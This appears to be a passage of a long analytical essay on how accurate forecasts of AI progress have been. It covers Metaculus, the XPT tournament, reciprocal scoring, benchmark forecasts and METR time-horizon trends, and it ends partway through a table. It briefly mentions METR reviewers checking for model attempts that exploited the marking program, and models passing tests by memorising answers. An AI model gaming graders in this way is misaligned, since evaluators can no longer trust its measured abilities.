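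The 50% baseline is also weak. Metaculus notes in a later report on a bot tournament that 70% of the questions on its main feed resolve to no. If AI questions follow the same pattern, a person who answered 30% to everything would score 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Against that baseline, the community's skill falls from 0.17 to about 0.01, and the Metaculus prediction's from 0.27 to 0.13. These figures are only indicative, because the AI questions may have had a different share of yes answers. That share is easy to count, and any analysis of this kind should include it. For the questions about quantities, an even spread over the permitted range is similarly easy to beat, because question writers usually leave plenty of room on both sides. A trend baseline would have been a better test.

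Comparing the AI score with the site's other scores doesn't settle the question either, because AI questions may be harder than most. *Exploring Metaculus' community predictions* gives a mean Brier score of 0.126 over all questions, much better than the AI score of 0.207, but the averages for individual categories mostly range from 0.04 to 0.45.

The 2023 analysis weights each forecast by how long it stood, so a forecaster gains little by waiting, but it does not score forecasts made years ahead separately from those made in the last week. The analysis also came from the organisation whose record it assessed. When a reader asked for the data and code, one of the analysts pointed to the site's public data interface and offered to share the code, which was part of a larger project.

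Open Philanthropy (2023), a funder of forecasting research, published a slightly newer analysis covering 69 resolved questions out of 111, with horizons from six months to more than six years. It broke accuracy down by subject, number of forecasters and horizon. It also cites a 2021 study of 64 AI questions that found weak and inconclusive evidence of a bias towards expecting faster progress, the opposite of the XPT's error. Both analyses stop in mid-2023, before AI won Olympiad gold and before most of the advances that surprised the XPT's forecasters. The direction of the error may well have changed since then, but establishing that would require a new audit of the same site.

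### From short-range accuracy to long-range claims

The XPT's organisers hoped that short-range results would help people decide whose long-range forecasts to believe. The median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100, the median superforecaster gave 1%, and four months of argument changed few minds. If the most accurate forecasters on the 38 resolved questions had tended towards higher or lower estimates of risk, outsiders would have had some reason to do the same.

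The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between short-range accuracy and beliefs about each of the long-term risks, none of them statistically significant. This may be partly because 38 related questions measure accuracy too roughly. Suppose, as an invented example, that participants' scores on a second set of 38 questions had a correlation of only 0.25 with their scores on the first. Measurement error would then halve any true correlation between accuracy and risk beliefs (√0.25 = 0.5). A true correlation of 0.3 would show up as about 0.15, but an audit of 169 people has at least an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it is about 0.22 or larger. The audit could therefore easily have missed a moderate correlation.

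*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long range but not for the short range. If two camps expect much the same from the next two years, what happens in those years can't show which camp is right, and asking more questions of the same kind won't help. To make short-range questions bear on the dispute, organisers need to find ones on which the camps disagree.

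Some of the 2030 questions meet that condition. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI experts 9%. If he does, the groups' logarithmic scores will be 4.6 and 2.4, a wide gap but one based on a single event and one man's judgement. If he does not, the scores will be 0.01 and 0.09, too close to separate the groups much.

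Coherence can be checked without waiting. After the tournament, the institute asked participants for the chance of "transformative AI" by 2070, which it defined as a year in which world output rises more than 15% above its previous peak. The same survey asked for the chance of such a year by 2100, without mentioning AI. The second event includes the first, so its probability can't be lower. These are the medians that Hadshar gives:

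| Group | By 2070, as "transformative AI" | By 2100, as economic growth |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 3.8% | 3% |
| All experts | 16% | 10% |
| AI experts | 15% | 5% |

All three groups gave the longer deadline a lower probability. In each group, the same number of people answered both questions, so different samples probably don't explain this. The label probably made people think of AI in one question and ordinary economic history in the other. The survey didn't reward accuracy, and people may have answered quickly, but the AI experts' estimate still changed by a factor of three in the wrong direction.

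Very small probabilities are even less reliable. A comment under the institute's 2023 announcement cites a test in which members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", than when they answered in percentages. An institute employee replied that the size of the effect had surprised the staff, and expected it to be smaller among the tournament's participants. Until someone repeats the test on those participants, nobody knows how much a 1% forecast depends on having been asked for as a percentage.

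For questions that nobody can score for decades, the XPT used reciprocal scoring, a method that rewards people for predicting other forecasters. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, set it out as follows:

1. Recruit people with good forecasting records and divide them into two groups that cannot communicate.
2. Ask each person to predict the median forecast of the other group.
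3. Pay each person more the smaller the squared distance between their prediction and that median.

Rewarding forecasters for predicting what careful forecasters will say is meant to make them work out the answer carefully, but they would also be paid in full if they all gave the same answer without doing the work. Suppose three forecasters win a prize only if they agree on how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. All three could say zero, or repeat the first number they find online, and none would gain by changing their answer alone. Karger and colleagues show that one forecaster who always does the work can rule this out, provided that the others know such a person is present and expect anyone who does the work to reach the same answer. The second assumption is a strong one for AI, where people who have studied the subject for years reach very different answers.

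An experiment randomly assigned people to reciprocal scoring, ordinary proper scoring or a control group with no reward for accuracy, using questions whose answers could be checked. Reciprocal scoring produced forecasts about as accurate as proper scoring, and both did better than the control group. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review, reports that people under reciprocal scoring also spent as much time and consulted as many sources as those under proper scoring. It warns that skilled forecasters may be better at colluding, and that experts may hold back what only they know.

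Karger and colleagues accept that private information is a problem, because a forecaster who has read an untranslated article does best to ignore it if the other group won't have seen it. They propose large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of discovering the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This works for facts that anybody might look up, but not for an engineer's knowledge of an unreleased AI system, which the other group has no way of discovering.

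Reciprocal scoring could have ranked forecasters on the Olympiad question in the wrong order for three years. Suppose the other group's median probability of AI winning gold by July 2025 had been 2.3%, the superforecasters' actual figure, and that penalties equal the squared distance from that median. A forecaster who said 2.3% would have had a reciprocal penalty of zero, and one who said 40% a penalty of 0.14. Once AI won gold, their Brier scores would have been 0.95 and 0.36, respectively.

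The XPT provides a partial check on the method. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the participants who best predicted other participants' views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction, and it was testing whether this ability was an early sign of reliability. The 2025 audit found no link between this ability and accuracy about the world. So few questions have resolved that the two results could still be compatible, but for now skill at predicting other forecasters is weak evidence that someone can predict AI well.

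## Forecasts of benchmark scores for 2025 and 2026

Forecasts of benchmark scores are among the easiest AI predictions to check, because the outcome is a number and is often known within a year or two. Forecasters in the XPT underestimated scores on three benchmarks, as forecasters in an earlier contest had. Survey respondents who follow AI closely were much more accurate about scores for the end of 2025. The LEAP panel's forecasts for 2026 and later have again been too low.

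### The 2021 contest

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley opened a contest to forecast the best scores on four benchmarks as of 30 June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Two of the benchmarks were MATH and MMLU, which the XPT later used. Forecasters gave full probability distributions on the platform Hypermind and competed for $5,000 per question.

Steinhardt (2022) reported the first results in *AI forecasting one year in*. The best MATH score was 6.9% when the contest began. Forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, and the result was 50.3%. On MMLU, they expected 57.1%, and the result was 68%. Both results lay in the far tails of the forecast distributions. Scores on a video benchmark also rose somewhat faster than expected, while scores on a test of image recognition under deliberate attack rose somewhat more slowly.

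The large error on MATH came from a result published on the day the forecasts resolved, when a model called Minerva raised the record from about 7% to 50.3%. The forecast of 12.7% was therefore about 38 points too low. If the result had come out a day later, the forecast would have been about 6 points too high, and a forecast of no change would have been almost exactly right. Because benchmark records rise in jumps, scoring forecasts at several dates, as this contest planned to do, is fairer than scoring them at one.

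Hypermind also limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter. Eli Lifland, a participant, thought there was a 40% chance that a wider distribution would have brought the MMLU result inside his 90% range. For MATH, he was 90% sure that the result would still have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, about $2,500 for a MATH forecast without this limit. They gave only about a 25% chance that the 2026 score would exceed Minerva's 2022 score.

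Steinhardt also registered forecasts for the second year. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the MATH result of 69.6% fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th. Metaculus did slightly better, while Hypermind's forecasters again put almost no probability on the actual MMLU score. Steinhardt judged these forecasts by where the results fell and published no forecast scores. Two outcomes are also too few to rank the forecasters reliably.

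Steinhardt had written down reasons as well as numbers, and later checked the reasons. Most of the expected improvements had happened, but Steinhardt had forgotten that larger models would also train on more data. Checking reasons is useful when there are too few outcomes to compare scores.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The website AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, ran a survey from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) sets out the survey's questions and the rules for resolving them. The 421 respondents came mostly through AI Digest's newsletter and social media. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, half the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

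The table gives the median forecasts for the end of 2025. The starting scores include those OpenAI reported for o3, a model it announced while the survey was open. On RE-Bench, a solution by human experts scores 1.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine-learning research problems | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Reported problems in Python software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
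| Cybench | Cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics problems | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

Epoch AI concluded that the median forecast was mostly right, but did not compare it with a baseline. On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the median forecast missed by 10.1 points on average. A forecast of no change from the starting scores would have missed by 30.3 points, so the skill score is about 0.67.

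Most of that skill came from Cybench and OSWorld, where scores rose by nearly 50 points. On SWE-bench Verified, the median forecast was off by 7.1 points and a forecast of no change would have been off by 9.2, so the skill was only 0.23. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* notes that the scenario *AI 2027* overestimated progress on this benchmark as well.

The weak result on SWE-bench Verified depends on the starting score. OpenAI's 71.7% for o3 was the best of five attempts at each problem, and the survey's rules allowed only one. Using the best score that met the rules, 62%, raises the no-change error to 18.9 points and the skill to 0.62. The organisers also told respondents that the Cybench record was 35%, unaware that a US government institute had measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. These two corrections almost cancel out in the four-benchmark average, which leaves the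 overall skill at 0.67.

The pooled median forecast for FrontierMath has a skill of 0.96, but it combines two groups that were wrong in opposite directions. The median of forecasts made before OpenAI announced o3 was about 30 points too low, and the median of those made afterwards was about 10 points too high. When each group is scored against the record it could have known about (2% and 24%, respectively), their skills are roughly 0.2 and 0.4.

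Individual rankings have the same problem, because they depend partly on how early each person answered. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who works there, came 41st of 413 forecasters overall but eighth of the 138 who answered before the o3 announcement. The organisers handled another conflict of interest well, in that Lifland stayed anonymous on the leaderboard because he chose the scoring method and judged the outcomes.

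The survey's accuracy on benchmarks doesn't show that its respondents are right about when human-level AI will arrive. The AI Futures Project wrote that the good benchmark forecasts would "naively" suggest that human-level AI was on track for 2030, but Epoch AI found no significant difference in benchmark accuracy between people who expected it by 2030 and people who expected it later.

The median forecast for Cybench was 20 points too low. Some respondents had expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores that might attract scrutiny. Published scores depend on what companies are willing to report as well as on what their models can do, so a forecaster who judges the technology correctly can still get the score wrong by misjudging what the company will publish.

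### Comparing the survey with a trend

The survey materials include one earlier OSWorld record, 12.24% in April 2024, which allows a rough trend baseline. A straight line through that score and the 24.5% at the end of 2024 gives 43% for the end of 2025. An S-shaped curve from 0% to 100% through the same two points gives 54%. The survey's forecast of 60% was closer to the result than either, with a skill of 0.58 against the line and 0.34 against the curve. However, a trend based on two points is fragile, and the materials had no comparable earlier scores for the other percentage benchmarks.

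Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, supply a better baseline for three of the five benchmarks. They published their forecasts in February 2025, shortly after the survey closed, using a method with two steps:

1. Draw a straight line through the release dates of leading models and their ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one.
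2. Fit an S-curve that converts ratings into benchmark scores, and use it to find the score for the rating expected at a future date.

The forecasts below are for January 2026, almost the same date as the survey's.

| Benchmark | Survey | Trend | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 62% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 1.1 | 0.73 | 1.13 |

On SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, the mechanical trend forecast missed by 11 points on average and the survey by 14. The survey was far more accurate on RE-Bench, but the trend there was based only on tests in which nobody had tried hard to get the best performance out of the models, so only the first two benchmarks allow a fair comparison.

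Benchmark scores depend heavily on how hard people work to raise them. Pimpale and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified with a simple program that let it use a few tools, and it solved about 33% of the problems. The best public system using the same model solved 62.2%. They therefore published a separate forecast for simple systems, 54% in January 2026. A forecasting question about "the best score" that doesn't specify the permitted tools and number of attempts could have two defensible answers almost 30 points apart.

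Pimpale and colleagues also tested their method on past data, which most forecasters don't do. They divided 38 models into four groups by release date, fitted the method to the oldest group and predicted the next, then repeated this with more data each time. In this rolling-origin test, the typical error for the best models was 9.5 points. An S-curve fitted directly to release dates had an error of 12.5 points, so their method's extra step reduced the error by about a quarter. But some of the test periods were only two months long, and these provide little evidence about the accuracy of forecasts a year ahead.

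They warned that their forecasts might be too low because the method ignored the newer practice of giving models more computing time to reason. The forecasts were too low on Cybench and RE-Bench but too high on SWE-bench Verified.

### The expert panel's forecasts for 2026

LEAP asked its panel about FrontierMath in the summer of 2025, when the record was 19%. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that the median expert expected 75% in 2030, and that only 23% of the experts expected 90% or more by then. The median member of the public expected 27% in 2025, 38% in 2027 and 50% in 2030. The record was already about 41% at the end of 2025, and Todd reports that it reached 94% by September 2026.

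We can already estimate the experts' error for 2030, because the best score on a fixed test cannot fall. The record in 2030 would be between 94% and 100%, so the median expert would have missed by 19 to 25 points.

Forecasts of FrontierMath for the end of 2025 varied widely. Members of the public in LEAP forecast 27%, which was much further from the result than the 40% forecast in AI Digest's survey, even though they had about half a year more information. On Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024), 15 forecasters at one point had a median of 65.7%, which was 25 points too high. Its skill was −0.5 relative to a forecast of no change from o3's 24%. Expecting fast progress helped on some benchmarks and hurt on others, so it isn't enough to make someone a good forecaster.

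In late 2025, LEAP asked experts to forecast the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%. If that figure is right, the median forecast for 2026 was at least 39 points too low before the year began.

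A commenter on the institute's post suggested caution about the size of the jump. The benchmark had only 15 hard problems, so each was worth nearly 7 percentage points. When LEAP asked the question, four models shared the record with one problem each, but together they had solved three different problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, only two of which no earlier model had solved.

With so few problems, luck can also raise the record. Suppose ten models each have a 10% chance of solving each problem, independently. The chance that at least one of them solves three or more of the 15 is about 87%, so the record will probably be at least 20%, twice each model's expected score. Forecasters who predict the best score on a small test have to allow for the number of models that will take it.

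LEAP's third forecast for 2026 was about time horizons, the length of software task that AI completes with a given success rate. In April and May 2026, the panel forecast the longest horizon AI would reach at 80% success by the end of the year. The starting value was 1.5 hours, and the median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 8 May, three days before the survey closed, the research organisation METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

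The public's forecast for December was therefore already too low in May. The experts and superforecasters expected an increase of less than half an hour over the remaining seven months. An auditor should score answers from before and after 8 May separately, because people who answered later could have used the new result. Todd forecast 6 hours, and in October he still thought that was on track.

### Percentages near 0 and 100

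Todd traces some of his early errors to reading benchmark scores in percentage points. A rise from 2% to 4% doubles the number of problems a system can solve, and a rise from 96% to 98% halves the number it fails, though each is a gain of only two points. Near either limit, a score can also move only a few points, so forecasts there have small errors even when they are badly wrong about the rate of progress.

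The logit scale corrects for this. It replaces a score p, written as a fraction, with the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

| Change in score | Percentage points | Change in logit |
|---|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | 2 | 0.71 |
| 10% to 12% | 2 | 0.20 |
| 10% to 20% | 10 | 0.81 |
| 45% to 55% | 10 | 0.40 |
| 96% to 98% | 2 | 0.71 |

A straight line on the logit scale becomes an S-curve in percentages, rising slowly at both ends and fastest at 50%. LEAP's respondents disagreed about where FrontierMath was on such a curve. One optimist expected progress to speed up as scores approached 50%. Pessimists commonly thought that the fastest progress was over and that scores would soon flatten. With the record at 19%, the pessimists' view makes sense only if scores leveled off far below 100%.

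The record on FrontierMath rose from 1.03% in June 2024 to 29% in August 2025. Extending those two points in a straight line on each scale gives different forecasts:

| Date | Percentage scale | Logit scale | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 37% | 54% | 40.7% |
| September 2026 | 55% | 92% | 94% |

The plain percentage trend was much closer to the result at the end of 2025, but the logit trend was much closer nine months later. Someone who chose between them after seeing either result could have made trend extrapolation look excellent. An evaluator therefore has to choose the scale in advance, along with the rest of the baseline.

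Forecast skill also depends on the scale used to measure error. When error is measured in logits instead of percentage points, the AI Digest survey's overall skill relative to a no-change forecast falls from 0.67 to 0.61. On SWE-bench Verified, with 71.7% as the starting score, it falls from 0.23 to −0.07. The survey's forecast of 88% implied 12 failures per 100 problems, compared with 19 in the actual result and 28 under no change. The survey was closer than the no-change forecast in percentage points, but slightly further away in logits, which measure the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures.

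Converting to logits preserves the order of scores, so a median forecast of 60% is still the median afterwards. The CRPS remains proper if the organiser announces the conversion in advance. But scores of 0% and 100% have no finite logit, so the organiser needs a rule for them.

A benchmark's real ceiling may also be below 100%. Epoch AI cites estimates that 5% to 10% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified are flawed. Together, all the models it had tested solved only 87% of the problems, less than the survey's median forecast for a single system. RE-Bench scores are not capped at 100%, so Pimpale and colleagues set the top of their curve at 1.67, the average of the highest scores that experts thought achievable. Some AI Digest respondents forecast scores above 1.82, Epoch AI's own estimate of the maximum, apparently without considering that a maximum existed.

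### How wide the ranges should be

AI Digest also invited respondents to give 80% ranges. Epoch AI published the share of those ranges that contained the result:

| Question | Valid ranges | Share containing the result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 149 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 146 | 87.0% |
| Cybench | 130 | 70.0% |
| OSWorld | 127 | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 132 | 76.5% |
| AI companies' revenue | 111 | 57.7% |

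Across the five benchmarks, 81% of 684 ranges contained the result, which is almost exactly the right share. However, those ranges concern only five outcomes. If all respondents had given the same range on a question, that question's share would have been either 0% or 100%, however many people answered. The OSWorld result rose from 66.3% to 72.6% after Epoch AI published its analysis, and the share in the table may use the old figure. The revision doubled the median forecast's error on OSWorld, from 6.3 to 12.6 points.

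Ranges were optional, and the fewer than half of respondents who gave valid ones may have been more careful than the rest. The revenue forecasts were much worse. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. Good calibration on benchmarks doesn't necessarily carry over to other measures of AI progress.

An evaluator can sometimes detect overconfidence before any outcome is known. The AI security researcher Nicholas Carlini asked his readers for 90% ranges on questions about AI's future, and many gave ranges so narrow that they could not all be right. If half of a group answers 10% to 20% and the other half answers 40% to 60%, no result can fall in more than half of their ranges, but calibrated 90% ranges should contain the result about nine times in ten. Either some members are overconfident, or the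 group was unlucky on this question in a way that should not recur across many others.

LEAP's figures allow a rough version of this check. For FrontierMath in 2030, the typical member of the public gave a 50% range of 36% to 65%, but half of the public's median forecasts fell outside 35% to 70%. If the medians follow a bell curve and everyone's range is about as wide as the typical one, no result could fall inside more than about 42% of the ranges. If the same pattern held across many questions, the ranges would be too narrow on average, whatever the results.

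The Forecasting Research Institute also publishes pooled distributions, which combine each expert's uncertainty with the disagreement between experts. Each source accounts for about half of the total variance, so pooling doubles the variance and makes the combined forecast about 40% wider than a typical expert's own. The pooled distribution is the better measure of the panel's uncertainty, because a chart of median forecasts leaves out about half of it.

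### Benchmarks that change or lose their meaning

In February 2026, OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems during training, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. The AI Digest forecasts had resolved two months earlier. Pimpale and colleagues had also forecast when a system would reach 90%, with a best estimate of March 2026 and a 95% range extending to September 2027. That score would now be hard to interpret, because if a test rejects correct solutions, a model may pass it only by remembering the expected answer. A higher score could therefore reflect more memorisation rather than more skill.

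FrontierMath changed while LEAP's forecasts were still open. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes an update in June 2026 that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. In the main set, Epoch AI corrected 123 problems and removed five, leaving 295. If the errors in all 128 problems had caused the test to mark correct answers wrong, a perfect system could have scored only 57% on the old version, and the 75% that experts forecast would have been impossible. The highest possible score was probably above 57%, because some errors may not have affected the answer.

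The record of 94% came three months after the update, so it was probably set on the corrected test, and some of the rise from 41% may come from better answer keys. Measuring how much would require running the same model on both versions. OSWorld's maintainers also changed most of its tasks in July 2025, and about a tenth of them depend on live web pages, so its starting score and final result don't measure quite the same thing.

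Replacing a measure can change a forecaster's score more than differences in skill do. The AI Digest survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings in four areas, but OpenAI replaced the rating system in April 2025. Binksmith and colleagues wrote in May that they would not be able to resolve the question about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Epoch AI's later results count it as a yes. The median respondent had given it a 30% chance, compared with 60% and 65% for two other areas where OpenAI did raise the rating. The average Brier score for those two areas is 0.14, but adding the disputed question raises it to 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time.

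Voiding every question whose benchmark disappears is simple but biases the results. People retire benchmarks when AI systems get nearly everything right, which happens soonest when progress is fast. Voiding those questions would therefore remove many of the forecasts that were too low and make the remaining forecasts look better. An organiser can avoid this by freezing a copy of the test and its rules. If that is impossible, the highest valid score so far still sets a minimum for what the best score would have been, and can show that a forecast was too low.

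Composite measures can also track progress after individual benchmarks are saturated. Epoch AI's *Epoch impact report 2025* describes an index that draws on more than three dozen benchmarks and uses at least four scores for each model. A forecast of such an index needs a fixed version too, because adding a benchmark or changing the formula can alter the scores of existing models. Chatbot Arena ratings, which Pimpale and colleagues used, have no upper limit, but they depend on which other models are in the comparison. A rating forecast for 2026 therefore describes how good a model would be relative to those of early 2025, but by then the site may be comparing a quite different set of models.

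## Extending the trend in how long a task AI can complete

Unlike benchmark percentages, the time horizons that METR measures have no ceiling, so analysts can plot them against models' release dates and extend the trend line. Many forecasts now do this, including the timelines model behind *AI 2027*. The result depends heavily on where the line begins, and time horizons are themselves rough estimates.

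### From pass or fail to a doubling time

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure. METR had found that the time experts need for a task strongly predicts whether a model will succeed at it. AI agents often know how to do each step but struggle to string many steps together, so longer tasks are harder for them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

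1. METR collects software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks that a program can mark automatically.
2. It pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate.
3. Each model attempts each task several times, and METR records a pass or a fail. Reviewers check for attempts in which the model exploited the marking program instead of doing the task.
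4. For each model, METR fits a curve relating the chance of success to the length of the task. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the 50% time horizon.
5. METR plots the horizons of record-setting models against their release dates on a logarithmic scale and fits a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time.

In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gives the curve in the fourth step. It is equivalent to

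Chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 2 hours and β is 1, the model has an 80% chance on a 30-minute task and a 20% chance on an 8-hour one. If β is 0.5, the 50% horizon is still 2 hours, but the 80% horizon drops from 30 minutes to 7.5.

The 80% horizon is therefore not a separate measurement. In an earlier note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) warns that a model improving only on its hardest tasks can get a shorter 80% horizon, because the curve has too few parameters to fit both the easiest and the hardest tasks.

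METR groups similar tasks into families and weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks. It computes the 95% interval by repeatedly redrawing the families, tasks and attempts at random and refitting the curve each time.

On tasks of about 2 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 2-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model has a 50% chance of success on each 2-hour task.

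### Where the line begins

METR's first fit, to models released from 2019 to early 2025, gave a doubling time of about seven months. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated 14 models. The doubling time over the whole period stayed the same, with METR reusing its old estimates for the earliest models. Over shorter periods it fell:

| Models in the fit | Doubling time, 170 tasks | Doubling time, 228 tasks |
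|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

In November 2025 the record was about 5 hours, set by Claude Opus 4.5. The end of 2026 was 13 months away, so a forecaster who expected it to double every d months would predict a record of 5 × 2^(13/d) hours by then.

| Doubling time | Source | Growth per year | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
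|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | Fit since 2019 | 3.3 times | 18 hours |
| 4 months | Roughly the fit since 2023 | 8 times | 48 hours |
| 3.6 months | Reported in November 2026 | 10 times | 61 hours |
| 2.9 months | Fit since 2024 | 17 times | 110 hours |

The longest projection is six times the shortest, although all four start from the same point and assume steady doubling. Nobody making the forecast at the start of 2026 had the 3.6-month figure.

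The starting point is also uncertain. METR's original 95% interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, as noted in a comment on *How to game the METR plot*. With a four-month doubling time, extrapolating from the two ends gives 17 and 194 hours.

Forecasters have reasons to prefer recent data. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics. AI companies can check answers automatically in those fields, which suits reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards correct results. Most of METR's tasks are of this kind. But shorter periods contain fewer models. METR's first report suggested a doubling every three to five months since 2024, and *METR Time Horizons* notes that this estimate rested on only six data points.

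The shape of the trend is also uncertain. METR found that steady doubling fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. METR does not fit an S-curve, because tiny differences in the early data would greatly change the predicted ceiling. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four reasonable curves to the newer data. They matched the past about equally well but gave very different forecasts, so a good fit to past data can't show which curve to extend.

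### Testing the line on past dates

A rolling-origin test can compare such choices by the forecasts they would have produced. The evaluator fixes the rules in advance, such as "fit every model since 2019" and "fit the past two years", and applies each rule at successive past dates to forecast the record three, six and twelve months later. Each forecast may use only the horizons METR had published by then, without later revisions.

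METR's January 2026 revision, for example, cut the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. Running the test on the revised figures would give a forecaster in 2025 a steeper trend than METR had published at the time. METR has released both versions of its data, so a full test is possible.

The published doubling times are enough to outline the choices forecasters had. In March 2025, they could choose seven months or about four, the middle of METR's tentative range of three to five. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) gave 210 days for the whole period and 135 days for 2025 alone. In January 2026, METR's figures ranged from 196 days for the whole period to 89 days for the period since 2024.

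The last outcome comes from METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, puts the time horizon of recent models such as GPT-6 Astra at about 40 hours, or one work week, and the doubling time at 3.6 months.

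The forecasts and results below are in hours. Each forecast starts from the record at the time and runs to the date of the outcome.

| Forecast made | Starting record | Outcome to predict | Whole-period trend | Recent trend | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 0.9 | Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 2.3 | 4.4 | 4.8 |
| August 2025 | 2.3 | Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 3.3 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| January 2026 | 5.3 | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 7.0 | 9.6 | 12.0 |
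| January 2026 | 5.3 | METR's update, November 2026 | 19 | 89 | about 40 |

Because horizons grow by multiplication, it makes sense to measure errors in doublings. A forecast of 20 hours and a result of 40 are one doubling apart. The whole-period trend was too low all four times, missing by 0.9 doublings on average, while the recent trend missed by 0.5. But the recent trend did well only on forecasts that covered nine months or less. Its forecast for a year ahead was more than a doubling too high, the worst miss in the table. METR's fit since 2023 would have given 36 hours for the same outcome, which is almost exactly right.

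Adopting the 2023 starting date for that reason would mean choosing the rule after seeing the result. The success also depends on how an evaluator dates the outcome. The table uses the date of METR's update, but METR's chart places models by release date. If the model came out two months before the update, the three fits would have predicted 16, 27 and 57 hours, and the fit since 2024 would have been the closest by a small margin. In any case, four forecasts that share starting points and outcomes are too few to choose a rule.

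They do provide some evidence against two expectations. Greenblatt had thought there were reasonably good arguments for an 8-hour horizon by August 2025, but the record that month was 2.3 hours. The post *METR Time Horizons* predicted that the pace would slow again in 2026 or 2027, but a doubling time of 3.6 months shows no clear slowdown so far.

METR's original chart showed a doubling every seven months, but Newsroom America and Faisal both describe it as showing a doubling every four. Although METR's estimate of the pace has nearly doubled since 2025, a reader who knew only these two accounts would think the trend had held steady.

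### Scoring a forecast for the end of 2026

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, forecast what the longest 50% horizon would be at the end of the year. (The LEAP panel's later forecast was for the 80% horizon.) Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40 (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The long-run trend pointed to somewhat under 20 hours, but she went higher because the recent trend might be faster.

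This forecast has a date, a measure and a distribution, so anyone can score it. The latest figure, about 40 hours, is at the top of her range. The year has a few weeks left, though, and another 41 days at a doubling every 3.6 months would take the record to about 52 hours.

The weighted interval score, which the COVID-19 Forecast Hub used, suits forecasts that give a median and a range, and lower scores are better. Cotra's range should contain the outcome 60% of the time, so its interval score rises by 5 for each doubling the outcome falls outside it. The table compares her forecast with three single-number baselines, with everything measured in doublings.

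| Forecast | Score if the outcome is 40 hours | If it is 52 hours | If it is 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
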